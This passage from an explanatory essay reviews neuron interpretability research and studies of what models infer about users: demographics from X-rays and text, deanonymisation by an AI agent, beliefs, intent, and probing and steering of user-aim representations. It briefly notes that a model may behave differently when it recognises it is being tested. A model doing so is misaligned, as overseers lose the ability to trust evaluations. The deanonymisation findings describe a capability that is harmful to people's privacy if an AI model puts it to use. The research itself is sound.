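Cammarata gives two further reasons to doubt the old view of InceptionV1. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, which they interpreted as superposition. That interpretation requires a later part of the network to recover the car feature from the dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no part does, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right shape. He also retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99–100% of the improved version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mix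 of unrelated things expected if superposition were a response to a shortage of neurons.

In language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls *recursive generalisation*. As training goes on, a neuron also starts responding to things related to what it first detected, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

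### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Three figures from the essay and the reports about it circulated widely. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, to be interpretable. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model have just one main meaning. The third figure is for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its neurons can have negative as well as positive outputs, unlike the neuron worked out by hand earlier, and the two directions, called poles, may mean different things. His preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90% of these poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

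Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, praised the work but warned that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable. The two figures concern different models, and one counts neurons while the other counts poles. They also measure different things. The 2023 project had a language model write an explanation of each neuron and scored it by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. A neuron with one main function can still fail that test if the explanation is poor or if its weaker activations follow another pattern.

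The comparison within GPT-2 XL is more useful because the network didn't change between 2023 and 2026. The whole change from 1.7% to 70% therefore comes from better tools and a different question. With 500 neurons, chance could move the 70% by about four points either way. Changing what counts as one meaning could probably move it much further.

Cammarata says his Qwen3-32B figures depend on what counts as a single job and on how many of a neuron's weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. In the sets he has examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He gives a single score only because early readers felt lost without one, and he thinks why things share a neuron matters more than how many do.

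### The objections

Neel Nanda, lead author on the modular-addition work, now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. According to IBTimes UK, he found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Dean Ball's essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* shows, perhaps unintentionally, why the looseness matters. Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. A real neuron might work like that, but a clever person, or a language model told to look, can find something in common among almost any six objects. Fitting a label to a list after the fact therefore proves little. A good label should predict what else will activate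 the neuron, as "V shape" does for the pool table, and what will not.

Cammarata responds to this kind of criticism partly by arguing that people underestimate neurons. He thinks that when observers call a neuron polysemantic, it may often be because they have bad tools or haven't thought hard enough. He has also moved away from treating neurons as names for objects. Ball quotes him as saying that he now thinks of them more as "control flow", so that a neuron matters for what it lets through to the rest of the network and what it keeps out. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the standard for understanding a neuron harder to meet, since a list of images or sentences that activate a neuron can't show what it does to everything downstream.

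### What the technical paper tested

Many sceptics reserved judgement until 10 November 2026, when Goodfire published the technical paper that the essay had promised. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues including Cammarata (2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B instead of Qwen3-32B. The newer model is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each word to only a few of its many groups of neurons. The paper therefore supports the essay's general claim but does not confirm the figure of 90%.

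To test how many neurons matter at once, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for each word. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, so that they could group its activity by what it does in the network as well as by the texts that activate it. Most neurons had a single role, or one that was far more important than the others, though the researchers concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

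AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a separate model used the descriptions to tell passages in which a neuron fires from random text. It was right 95% of the time, but this is a fairly easy test because random text seldom has anything to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The descriptions therefore capture a lot of what neurons do when they fire strongly, which is when they have most of their influence. They are less reliable for weak activity.

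Later work partly supports these results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so its output is the same even though its inputs look unrelated. An existing automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

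Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons. They generally had to change many neurons at once to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented related concepts, so people could still read the fact from them, but only by considering them together.

Larger networks are harder to take apart. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a version of Goodfire's test to 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it had to keep rose about twentyfold. The author is pseudonymous and the post is new, though the measurement is simple enough for others to repeat.

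### From labelled parts to what they do together

Nanda's most serious objection would stand even if every neuron had a single, clear meaning. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers will understand some of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Neurons with harmless labels can together do something that none of the labels describes. Similarly, someone who knew only that one activation in the addition network stands for the cosine of an angle would not know that the network adds.

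Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, according to its published configuration. That makes 1,638,400 neurons, or 3,276,800 poles at two poles per neuron. If 2–4% of the poles are not yet understood, that is between about 65,500 and 131,000. These could conceivably include a mechanism for inferring motives, although nobody has shown that they do. Such a mechanism could equally well consist of neurons that already have labels, particularly since Cammarata reports that neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common he has found.

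Even if researchers labelled every pole correctly, they would still have to work out how the neurons interact. There are 1,638,400 × 1,638,399 ÷ 2, or about 1.34 trillion, possible pairs of neurons. Checking one pair every second would take more than 42,000 years, and mechanisms often involve far more than two neurons. The count also leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that moves information from one word to another.

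Most of those pairs don't matter, since many neurons are nearly inactive at any given moment and many have no effect on one another. But even if only one neuron in ten mattered for a given word, a smaller share than inneratom-ai measured in any Gemma 3 model, about 13 billion pairs would remain for that word alone. Researchers can't check every combination, so they have to decide where to look. That is much easier when they already know what the model is doing, as they did with rhymes and sums.

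Cammarata is more hopeful. He compares the work to a jigsaw or a crossword, in which each solved part makes its neighbours easier to solve. Bigger models also have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise, so he thinks it may be simpler to understand a whole network than to extract a vague concept such as deception. He expects AI agents to do much of the work. He suggests that this might be most of what the field needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

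Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability team, described the same gap in a July 2024 note in Transformer Circuits Thread. He wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem, followed by how to get from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model. If Cammarata is right, superposition was a smaller problem than it looked, and researchers can spend more of their time on understanding whole models.

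*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire pieces, revisits the reasons Anthropic researchers gave for this kind of work in 2021. They wrote that people routinely discover abilities in large models years after training, and hoped that reverse engineering could reveal such things in advance. That is useful testimony that hidden capabilities have turned up before. Their goal is demanding, because the behaviour that matters most may appear only on unusual inputs, while researchers usually label neurons from ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues found that their agents could write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion *tokens* (the words and word fragments that a model reads), so even a very large sample of ordinary text had not shown the full range of what those neurons respond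 to.

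## Tests of what models can infer about people

Researchers can test what a model infers about people without examining its inner workings. They give the model evidence about a person, ask a question about that person and compare the answer with the truth. Such tests can reveal unexpected abilities, and the best-documented example comes from medical images rather than language.

### Race in medical images

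Radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained image networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. They scored the networks by AUC, which for Black patients is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

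On chest X-rays, the networks scored between 0.94 and 0.99 for Black patients. They still scored 0.96 to 0.98 on collections of images they had not been trained on. They scored 0.92 on neck X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an ordinary explanation. Body-mass index alone, which should predict race well if the networks were detecting body size, scored only 0.55. Breast density and age together scored 0.61, and the patients' diagnoses did no better. Age, sex, disease and body build combined reached only 0.65. The signal also didn't come from one part of the image. Removing the brightest areas, where bone shows up, barely changed the score, and in most cases one ninth of an image worked almost as well as the whole. The networks could still predict race after one filter removed so much detail that the radiologists on the team weren't sure they were looking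 at an X-ray.

This search didn't rule out every explanation. A network trained on data with an equal spread of diseases scored 0.75, well below the other networks, so disease may have mattered more than the other checks suggest. Gichoya and colleagues also accepted that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

Later studies partly explain the result. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, predicted race with a score of 0.77 using only counts of how many pixels had each shade of grey. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the technical settings used to take and process an X-ray affect the predictions, partly because of biases in the original hospital data. *RadDiff* (2026) describes an AI system that puts the differences between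 two sets of images into words. Its developers compared X-rays that a network had confidently classed as White or Asian, and the differences mostly concerned medical procedure, such as the position of a breathing tube's tip, rather than anatomy. However, that network was only about 75% accurate, so it may have relied on different cues from those in the 2022 study.

Work on heart scans shows how a network can seem to detect one thing while detecting another. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found that networks trained on ultrasound videos from one hospital could predict sex fairly well at a second hospital (AUC 0.85), but race only weakly (0.63 to 0.71). They then skewed the data so that the White patients were mostly men and the other patients mostly women. The more they skewed it, the better the network appeared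 to predict race, until it scored about as well as a network predicting sex. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a study of heart MRI scans, found that most of the racial signal came from outside the heart, including from fat under the skin and flaws in the image.

Researchers therefore have several partial explanations but no complete one. The X-ray networks are a precedent for an undisclosed method, since they reached correct answers in a way that experts could neither see nor fully reconstruct. They are a weaker precedent for a hidden capability, because Gichoya and colleagues trained them to predict race, and the surprise was that the images contained that information at all.

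A separate question is whether networks learn to detect race without being trained to. Gichoya and colleagues thought that diagnostic networks appear to use race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained networks only to diagnose disease, froze them, and trained a small add-on to predict race from what the networks had computed. The add-on scored just 0.64. They also cite earlier work in which diagnostic networks relied on race only slightly, if at all.

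### Attributes and identities from text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine language models could infer eight personal attributes, including age, sex, location and income, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95% of the time. GPT-4 correctly placed one user in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers commonly make there. Software that strips out personal details didn't prevent such inferences, because it left behind slang and other small clues.

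The 85% score measures agreement with careful human readers. Staab and colleagues didn't know the users, so they decided the right answers by reading the comments themselves. They could also see which forum each comment came from, which the models could not, and could search the web in difficult cases. If a model had correctly inferred something about a user that no person could see in the text, the test would have marked it wrong or not scored it, so the test could not have detected the kind of ability that Gichoya and colleagues found. The average also mixes easy questions with hard ones. Of the 1,184 labels, 311 were for sex, where a random guess is right half the time, and only 53 were for income.

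Identifying a particular person is harder than guessing attributes, but the answer is easier to check. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to find the person on the web. The agent correctly named 226 (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25. In the rest, it almost always declined to guess. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

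Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on partly redacted interviews in which scientists described their work. The researchers checked the matches by hand and judged that the agent had identified nine of 33 scientists. They acknowledge that the Hacker News users were easier targets than most, since people who publish a link to their real name may not be guarding their anonymity. The agent had a summary of each person's whole posting history or an interview about their research, so these results don't show that a model can identify the author of a few sentences.

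Together, these studies are good evidence that language models can infer people's attributes, and sometimes their identities, from enough of their writing. They provide little evidence that the models use unfamiliar methods. Lermen and colleagues say their agents used clues that a skilled investigator would recognise, and that only the cost has changed.

### Beliefs

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to work out what other people believe and want. A common test is the false-belief story, in which someone finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. The child or model being tested is asked what that person thinks is inside. To answer "chocolate", it has to separate what the person believes from what is true.

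In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 false-belief tasks. Each task came with control versions in which the person's belief was correct, and a model had to get every version right to earn credit. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier studies. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) used a wider set of tests and compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it.

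Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, objected in 2023 to an early version of Kosinski's work. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, he made the bag transparent. The person could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. A model that tracked what she could see should not have made this mistake, but one that had learned how such stories usually end might. Kosinski's control versions address part of this objection, but they can't cover every possible change to a story.

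Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tried to make the memorised answer less useful by asking what a character would *do*. In one of their scenarios, a window's handle is broken and a speaker asks, "Can you open the window?" If the speaker doesn't know about the handle, this is a request, and a listener who does know should explain the problem. If both know, and the listener knows that the speaker knows, the speaker is more likely to be asking whether the window will open anyway. The model had to choose the listener's next action from four options. Across 200 simulations, it often chose an action that didn't fit the characters' beliefs.

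Lombardi and Lenci take this to suggest that earlier successes may have come from shallow statistical associations. Their abstract attributes the result to GPT-4, but they ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model, in November 2024, so the failure is weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026. A typical false-belief story also states who saw what, so a model can work out the belief from a few explicit facts, which real people rarely supply. The evidence that models can infer beliefs is therefore fairly good for short stories but much weaker for actual users.

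### Intent

In the window scenario, the listener has to work out the speaker's beliefs to recover the *immediate intent*, which is what the speaker wants from this particular remark. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, proposed a way to measure how well models recover this intent. They argue that a model that understands intent should give the same answers when only the wording of a request changes, and different answers when the purpose changes.

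One method divides the variation in a model's answers into three parts: variation between intents, variation between wordings of the same intent, and variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask a model to suggest a budget for a trip. For a cheap weekend, it suggests $100 on average with one wording and $120 with another. For a luxury weekend, it suggests $300 and $320. Its answers to any one prompt have a standard deviation of $20. The averages for the two intents, $110 and $310, are each $100 from the overall average of $210, so the variance due to intent is 100², or 10,000. The average for each wording is $10 from the average for its intent, which adds 10², or 100. The variation between repeated answers adds 20², or 400. Intent therefore accounts for 10,000 of the total variance of 10,500, or about 95%.

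Kunievsky and Evans produced their alternative wordings by translating prompts through a series of other languages and back into English. They tested five models from Meta's LLaMA and Google's Gemma families, none of them a frontier model, on requests about health, logistics, finance, travel and social planning. Intent usually accounted for a larger share of the variation in the larger models, but the increases were uneven and often small. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording.

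The measure rewards consistency, so a model could score well while giving consistently wrong answers. It also defines "intent" narrowly, as what the user wants the model to say. By this definition, two users have the same intent if both want the model to answer 1 or 0 with equal probability, even if one asks whether a fair coin will land heads and the other asks whether a random number between −1 and 1 is positive.

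Kunievsky and Evans's definition leaves out motives almost completely. A worried parent, a jealous partner and a person afraid of a stalker might all want a list of recently installed apps. A model that gave all three the same answer would satisfy the definition perfectly. If it detected fear in one person's phrasing and changed its answer, its score would fall. Kunievsky and Evans point out that small changes of style often go along with differences in a writer's mood or personality. They treat a model's response to these changes as a fault, but anyone studying motive inference would treat the changes as evidence.

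### How people react on average

A 2026 *Nature* study led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar tested a different ability, predicting how groups of people will behave. The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in all. In a typical survey experiment, groups read different messages and then answer the same questions. The *effect* is the difference between the groups' average answers. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer in the role of many different Americans, then compared the simulated groups' average answers.

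GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when the model's training data ended, so memory can't explain the result. But the model consistently overestimated the size of the effects, and it was less accurate on a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to pooled experts. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology's School of Economics and Finance, described the predictions as surprisingly good but stressed that they come with a warning.

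Other studies have also found that language models can predict the results of experiments on people. In an earlier test on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perception, Woike and his co-authors found a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4's forecasts and the real effects, against 0.87 for 119 human experts. For GPT-3.5, an older model, the correlation was only 0.07. The improvement between models was abrupt, but it was measured in just one experiment. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues found that further training on 2.9 million individual responses improved models' predictions for studies they had never seen.

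These results are good evidence that models have learned a lot about how people tend to react, but they don't show that a model can infer why a particular person acted. A charity might know that a certain letter raises the share of people who donate from 10% to 15% without knowing which donors gave because of the letter, or whether a given donor felt sympathy, guilt or a wish to impress a neighbour. A model could likewise predict the rise without representing any of those motives.

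### Why motives are hard to score

These tests give good evidence that models can infer people's attributes and average reactions, fairly good evidence for the beliefs of characters in stories, and limited evidence for immediate intent. None of them tests whether models can infer real people's underlying motives, and such a test would be hard to build.

To score a model's guess about a person's motive, a researcher needs to know the true motive, and people may lie about it. This makes it hard to test whether models can infer motives that people hide, which would be a worrying ability.

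People can also be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. If a model had answered "because it was on the right", a test that treated the shoppers' own explanations as the truth would have marked it wrong. The experimenters could tell that position mattered only because they had arranged the stockings and could compare many shoppers, which nobody can do for one person's single question to a chatbot.

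Asking observers to judge the motive doesn't solve the problem, because a model could then score well only by agreeing with them. If it inferred motives more accurately than the observers did, some of its correct answers would be counted as errors. Staab and colleagues' study had the same limitation.

A model could also score well just by knowing which motives are common. Suppose 70% of people who ask about recently installed apps are worried parents. A model that always answered "worried parent" would be right 70% of the time without having learned anything about the individual user. A good test would need cases where people make the same request for different reasons, and the rest of the conversation contains evidence of each person's reason.

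Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using games whose rules assign each player a motive, so that there is a true answer about what each player is trying to do. In Werewolf, one player is secretly the werewolf and tries to eliminate the others, who try to identify the werewolf. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models partial transcripts of Werewolf games and asked them 16 differently framed questions about whether a certain player was the werewolf. For the most capable models, a single estimated degree of belief predicted the answers well, so the answers were largely consistent with one another.

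However, Smolin and Wilder were mainly studying whether models behave as if they have beliefs, and coherent suspicions can still be wrong. The players in their transcripts were also language models, not people. A version with human players would test whether a model can detect an assigned aim, but people playing a part may reveal their aims differently from people with something real to hide.

### A minimum, with no maximum

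These tests can establish a minimum for a model's ability but not a maximum, as several of the studies show. The 2022 networks scored 0.81 when they predicted race from mammograms, and a network in a later study, *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, scored 0.95. The images came from different collections, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but 0.81 probably wasn't the most that a mammogram could reveal.

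A better procedure can also infer more from the same evidence. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, with a confidence threshold set so that 99% of accepted matches were correct. Searching for similar profiles found 4.4% of the true matches. Adding a step in which a language model reasoned about the best candidates raised this to 45.1%. A tester who used only the first procedure would have underestimated the risk about tenfold.

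Sometimes a model has made the inference but doesn't commit to it. When GPT-4 did badly on a faux pas test, Strachan and colleagues suspected it was overcautious about saying what the speaker knew. When they asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 did well. A low score can also be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

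Behavioural tests reveal even less about how a model reaches its answers. Duffy and colleagues' network produced better answers about race because it was detecting sex. The answers alone would not have shown this, and the researchers found it by changing the data. Ullman did something similar when he made the bag transparent. Such changes can rule out methods one at a time, but only those that a researcher has thought of. A model that correctly said a user was afraid of a stalker might have followed the clues in the conversation, recognised a common type of question, or used some regularity in the wording that no person has noticed. To tell these methods apart, researchers would need to look at what the model represents internally about the user's aims.

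## What models represent about a user's aims

To check whether a model has inferred something about a user, researchers usually train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads one property from the model's activations. The probe is separate from the model, but it calculates a weighted sum plus a bias, like the single neuron worked out by hand earlier.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has only two activations at some layer. Researchers want to know whether these differ between people who share their work hoping for praise and people who want criticism. They run four messages through the model and record the activations:

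| What the writer wants | Activations | First minus second | First plus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| Praise | (4, 2) | 2 | 6 |
| Criticism | (1, 3) | −2 | 4 |
| Criticism | (2, 4) | −2 | 6 |

Training might give the probe weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of 0, so that a positive score means the user wants praise. The researchers then test the probe on messages not used in training. If a message from someone who wants praise produces activations of (5, 2), the probe gives a score of 3 and classifies it correctly. Testing on new messages is important because a real layer has thousands of activations, and a probe with that many inputs can easily fit its training examples by chance. Researchers can estimate how much of the fit is due to chance by shuffling the labels, retraining the probe and measuring how well it predicts the shuffled labels.

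An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. If the next neuron adds the two activations, the sum can be 4 or 6 regardless of what the writer wants, so that neuron can't tell the two groups apart, even though the probe separates them perfectly.

Steering can settle whether the model uses the probe's direction. The researchers take the first criticism message, at (1, 3), and add twice the probe's direction, 2 × (1, −1), which moves it to (3, 1). Then they let the model write its reply. If the reply changes from criticism to praise, something later in the model responds to that direction. If the only later component is the neuron that adds the two values, the total stays at 4 and the reply doesn't change. Careful experimenters also push the activations equally far in random directions, because any large enough push can disrupt a reply.

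### A chatbot's estimate of its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used both methods on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. They lacked real conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, so they used language models to write 13,900 conversations with users of assigned types. After each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the activations at the end of that sentence. On conversations kept back for testing, the best probes were right 94–98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

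The added sentence might prompt the model to make an estimate it would not otherwise have made. But Chen and colleagues also trained probes on the activations at the end of the user's own last message, and these were still right 91–96% of the time.

The second set of probes also worked better for steering. For each attribute, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They had the chatbot answer each question twice, pushing its estimate of the user in opposite directions, and GPT-4 matched the answers to the right types of user for 93–100% of the questions. Some changes were troubling. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but when the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

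They then built a dashboard that showed the estimates during a conversation and let people change them, and tested it with 19 volunteers. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man who had said nothing about his gender, and the dashboard showed that it had classified him as a woman. This error is useful evidence because the probe correctly detected the chatbot's mistaken assumption about him.

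A chatbot can make inferences about its user that affect its answers without appearing in them. Some volunteers in one study were surprised that the chatbot had inferred anything about them. However, the study covered one model and a small, highly educated group, and people who write as themselves may give subtler clues than users invented to display their age or class.

Later studies found similar signals in other models. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), by Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, used the same unfinished sentence and trained probes on messages in which users introduced themselves. In every model tested, the probes reached 100% accuracy in identifying the user's demographic group within the first half of the layers. This perfect score is less impressive because some of the introductions stated the group outright.

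In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) measured how closely differences in a model's activations track changes in its recommendations. They gave five open models pairs of conversations that had the same outline and ended with a request for five films. One conversation in each pair contained cues about the user, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or the slang phrase "no cap", and the other had neutral remarks instead. In the conditions where the cues clearly changed the recommendations, larger differences in activations usually accompanied larger changes in the films, with a correlation of up to 0.87. The correlation was weak where the films hardly changed.

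Yan and colleagues also removed the direction associated with race from one of the models while it was answering. In conversations that also contained cues about age, removing it at the strongest setting cut the share of race-associated films by about 13 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds of a film per list. Removing a random direction made almost no difference. Telling a model to ignore demographics usually reduced the stereotyping less, and sometimes made it worse.

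A model that recommends films about Black history after someone mentions Kwanzaa might just be continuing the topic, without estimating anything about the person. Yan and colleagues accept that their design can't separate these two explanations, and they don't claim that the models infer who the user is. The same doubt applies to some extent to the dashboard, because a conversation written to sound like a child's probably also covers a child's topics.

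### From characters' beliefs to users' aims

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, credits Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) with using both probes and steering to study how models track the beliefs of story characters. In the popcorn story, a probe would have to detect both that the person believes the bag holds chocolate and that it actually holds popcorn. Steering the model's representation of that belief should then change its answer about the person but not its answer about the bag. Gu and colleagues (2024) found a gap between inferring a character's mental state when a question asks for it and using that inference to answer a question that depends on it without asking for it. Lombardi and Lenci's window scenario may have exposed the same weakness, since models had to predict what a listener would do.

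Users write the text a model reads, unlike story characters, whom the text describes. In a July 2026 paper, Kwon, an independent researcher, studied whether models also represent what a user is trying to get from them. Kwon knew of no earlier work that had treated a sender's goal this way. The paper is the most direct study of the question in this section, but it is a preprint with a single author.

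Kwon's main test used 60 objects that someone might have made. Each object appeared in two messages with the same ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." One message opened with the sender saying they were proud of the object, and the other with the sender asking to hear its flaws. The probe read the activations after the model had processed the whole message, just before it began its reply.

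A probe might succeed here by learning that "proud" goes with praise. To prevent this, Kwon wrote eight very different versions of each opening, trained the probe on seven pairs and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that only counted words scored 48%, no better than chance. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, the probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. Kwon takes this rise as a sign that the model computes the intent over several layers instead of copying it from the wording. When Kwon deliberately used wording that revealed the intent, the probe scored 100% even at layer 6.

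The probe also reached 100% in the other five models in the main comparison, which came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families and had up to 14 billion parameters. It scored 99% in versions of two models from before post-training, so the models apparently learned the distinction from predicting text.

The probe could also have been detecting whether someone gave an instruction, since only the people who wanted criticism gave one. Kwon therefore had the others give one too ("please just celebrate this with me"), and the probe still scored 90–100% in four models.

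### When nobody says what they want

Kwon's next test is closer to real motive inference, because the sender never stated a preference. The birdhouse might be a birthday present for the sender's mother, which suggests a wish for appreciation, or a portfolio piece, which suggests a wish for scrutiny. Kwon also tested messages in which someone described a difficulty without saying whether they wanted support or help solving it. In another comparison, the sender said outright whether they wanted to vent or get a solution.

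| What the sender wants | How the message shows it | Probe accuracy | Counting words | Did steering change replies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or criticism | Stated | 100% | 46–48% | Clearly in three of six models |
| Praise or criticism | Implied | 87–95% | 65% | No test reported |
| To vent or get a solution | Stated | 97–100% | 79% | Clearly in one of two models |
| Support or help | Implied | 71–86% | 57% | No more than random directions did |

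The scores are lower when the intent is only implied, but still well above those of the word counter. However, the probe might be detecting warmth instead of intent, since messages about birthday presents use warmer language than those about portfolios. Kwon therefore wrote new messages that varied warmth and intent separately. A probe trained on the warm messages identified intent in the neutral ones with 83% accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. This is fairly good evidence that the probe detects intent in Qwen, but weak evidence that it does in Llama.

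Controlling for warmth can't fully rule out that the probe is doing part of the inferring itself, since it learned to sort messages by labels Kwon chose. A model might represent only that one object is a gift and another is for professional use, without representing what either sender hopes to hear.

The best reply to this comes from a smaller experiment. Kwon trained a probe only on senders who stated what they wanted, then tested it on 23 messages that followed no template, such as one from someone who was six months sober and "wanted to tell someone". The probe classified all of them correctly, although it had not been trained to link such situations with a wish for praise. But 23 messages is very few, and Kwon wrote them. Messages from real senders, who could say what they had wanted, would make a much better test.

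### Representing an intent and acting on it

The probe always identified which users wanted praise, but Qwen2.5-3B often replied as if that information were unavailable. When users shared their work without asking for an opinion, the model gave a plain acknowledgement only 65% of the time and otherwise offered feedback. Qwen2.5-7B gave a plain acknowledgement 60% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 57%, compared with 82–93% for the other three models. Kwon used software to classify the replies by their wording, and three people who read a sample of 60 without knowing how each had been produced mostly agreed with its classifications.

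Steering changed the replies of the three weaker models. In Qwen2.5-3B, it raised the share of plain acknowledgements from 65% to 98%, about as much as an explicit instruction did (93%). A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the share to 45%.

Steering along the difference between the two groups' average activations at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate, did not work. Steering worked when Kwon used the probe's weights as the direction, at a layer chosen by trial and error. For two models, Kwon chose the layer using half of the objects and found that the effect also appeared in the other half. For the rest, Kwon used the same messages to choose the layer and measure the effect, so the results may overstate it.

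The comparison with random directions was also close. Steering Qwen2.5-3B towards criticism produced feedback on 17 of 24 messages, and steering it towards praise produced feedback on 3, a difference of 14. The best of 48 random directions produced a difference of 13. In Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding differences were 16 and 15.

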